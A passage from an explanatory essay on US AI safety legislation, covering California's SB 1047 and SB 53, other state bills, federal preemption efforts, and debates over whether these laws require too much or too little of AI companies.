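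The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". It still covers only the largest models, which was Newsom's objection to the first bill, and it adds the $500 million revenue test.

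*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared SB 1047 and SB 53 with four other state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that modest measures that mirrored what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding had failed. Legislators dropped the shutdown requirement from every later state bill. An earlier version of New York's bill would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but that rule was also removed. An audit requirement was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote.

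CSIS suggests that other states then moved towards SB 53. Newsom encouraged this by presenting the law as a blueprint for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The same few companies and many of the same experts also took part in each negotiation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped write California's expert report and was a vice chair of a group drafting the EU code.

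The finding fits what chemical and toy makers did, since both supported laws that required what they were already doing. Six bills are a small sample, though, and SB 1047 had enough votes but failed because the governor vetoed it. Illinois also passed compulsory audits despite the objections that had led to their removal elsewhere. Industry practice seems to have been the starting point for these laws, but not an absolute limit.

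### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried harder to stop the state laws than to replace them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the tax and spending bill that nearly closed the PCAOB, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

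An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. The White House asked Congress for a preemption law in March 2026. Meanwhile, New York amended its Act, and Illinois passed a new one that requires more than California's.

After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which future models with security risks would be released only after they had been "proven safe". The order issued in June was much weaker, creating a voluntary scheme in which companies let the government examine models before release, CSIS reports. The government's testing centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition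 to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Federal testing before release therefore depends on voluntary promises, as safety frameworks did before SB 53, so a company that stopped taking part would break no law.

The main proposal in the US House is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would adopt the main duties that states had already created and give a role to independent organisations that verify what developers do, an idea CSIS traces to laws in Virginia and Connecticut. In return, it would block state laws on AI development for three years. A stricter Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

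The effect of preemption on safety pledges would depend on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. If Congress copied the duty to follow a published framework into federal law, a company that broke its pledge would still face a penalty, enforced by a federal official. If Congress blocked the state laws and added nothing, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, pledges would again depend mostly on reputation. SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it, and it lets companies satisfy its incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

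A new Congress takes office in January 2027, after the November 2026 midterm elections, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so a law overriding the states will almost certainly need support from both parties. That favours a trade like the one in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, in which companies get a single set of rules and supporters of the state laws keep the substance of those laws. But the three state laws are similar, so companies have less to gain from the trade than they would if every state had different rules.

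### Too much law or too little

AI companies were divided over SB 53. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic supported the bill early but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. By September 2026 Altman was also calling for federal regulation, and for government help in arranging an international treaty to slow AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture",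 in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests.

Sacks's charge makes some economic sense. Testing and resident evaluators would raise smaller rivals' costs, as safety tests did for small toy workshops, and Anthropic already pays for some of this work. But the waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose a delay for itself. Sacks's argument also concerns motive, and a rule that a company wants for selfish reasons can still be one the public should want.

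Others think the existing laws require too little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that OpenAI's alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than honesty about a safety plan the company chooses itself.

CSIS points out that Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos and that no public authority could have made it do so. A different company might have released the model for commercial reasons, and none of the three state laws would have let an official stop that in advance. Amodei's plan would give the government a similar power earlier, at the training stage. CSIS doubts that any legal mandate would be enough by itself. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warns that skilled attackers can often get around companies' current safeguards. A developer could therefore comply fully with a strict law and still release a model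 that criminals can misuse.
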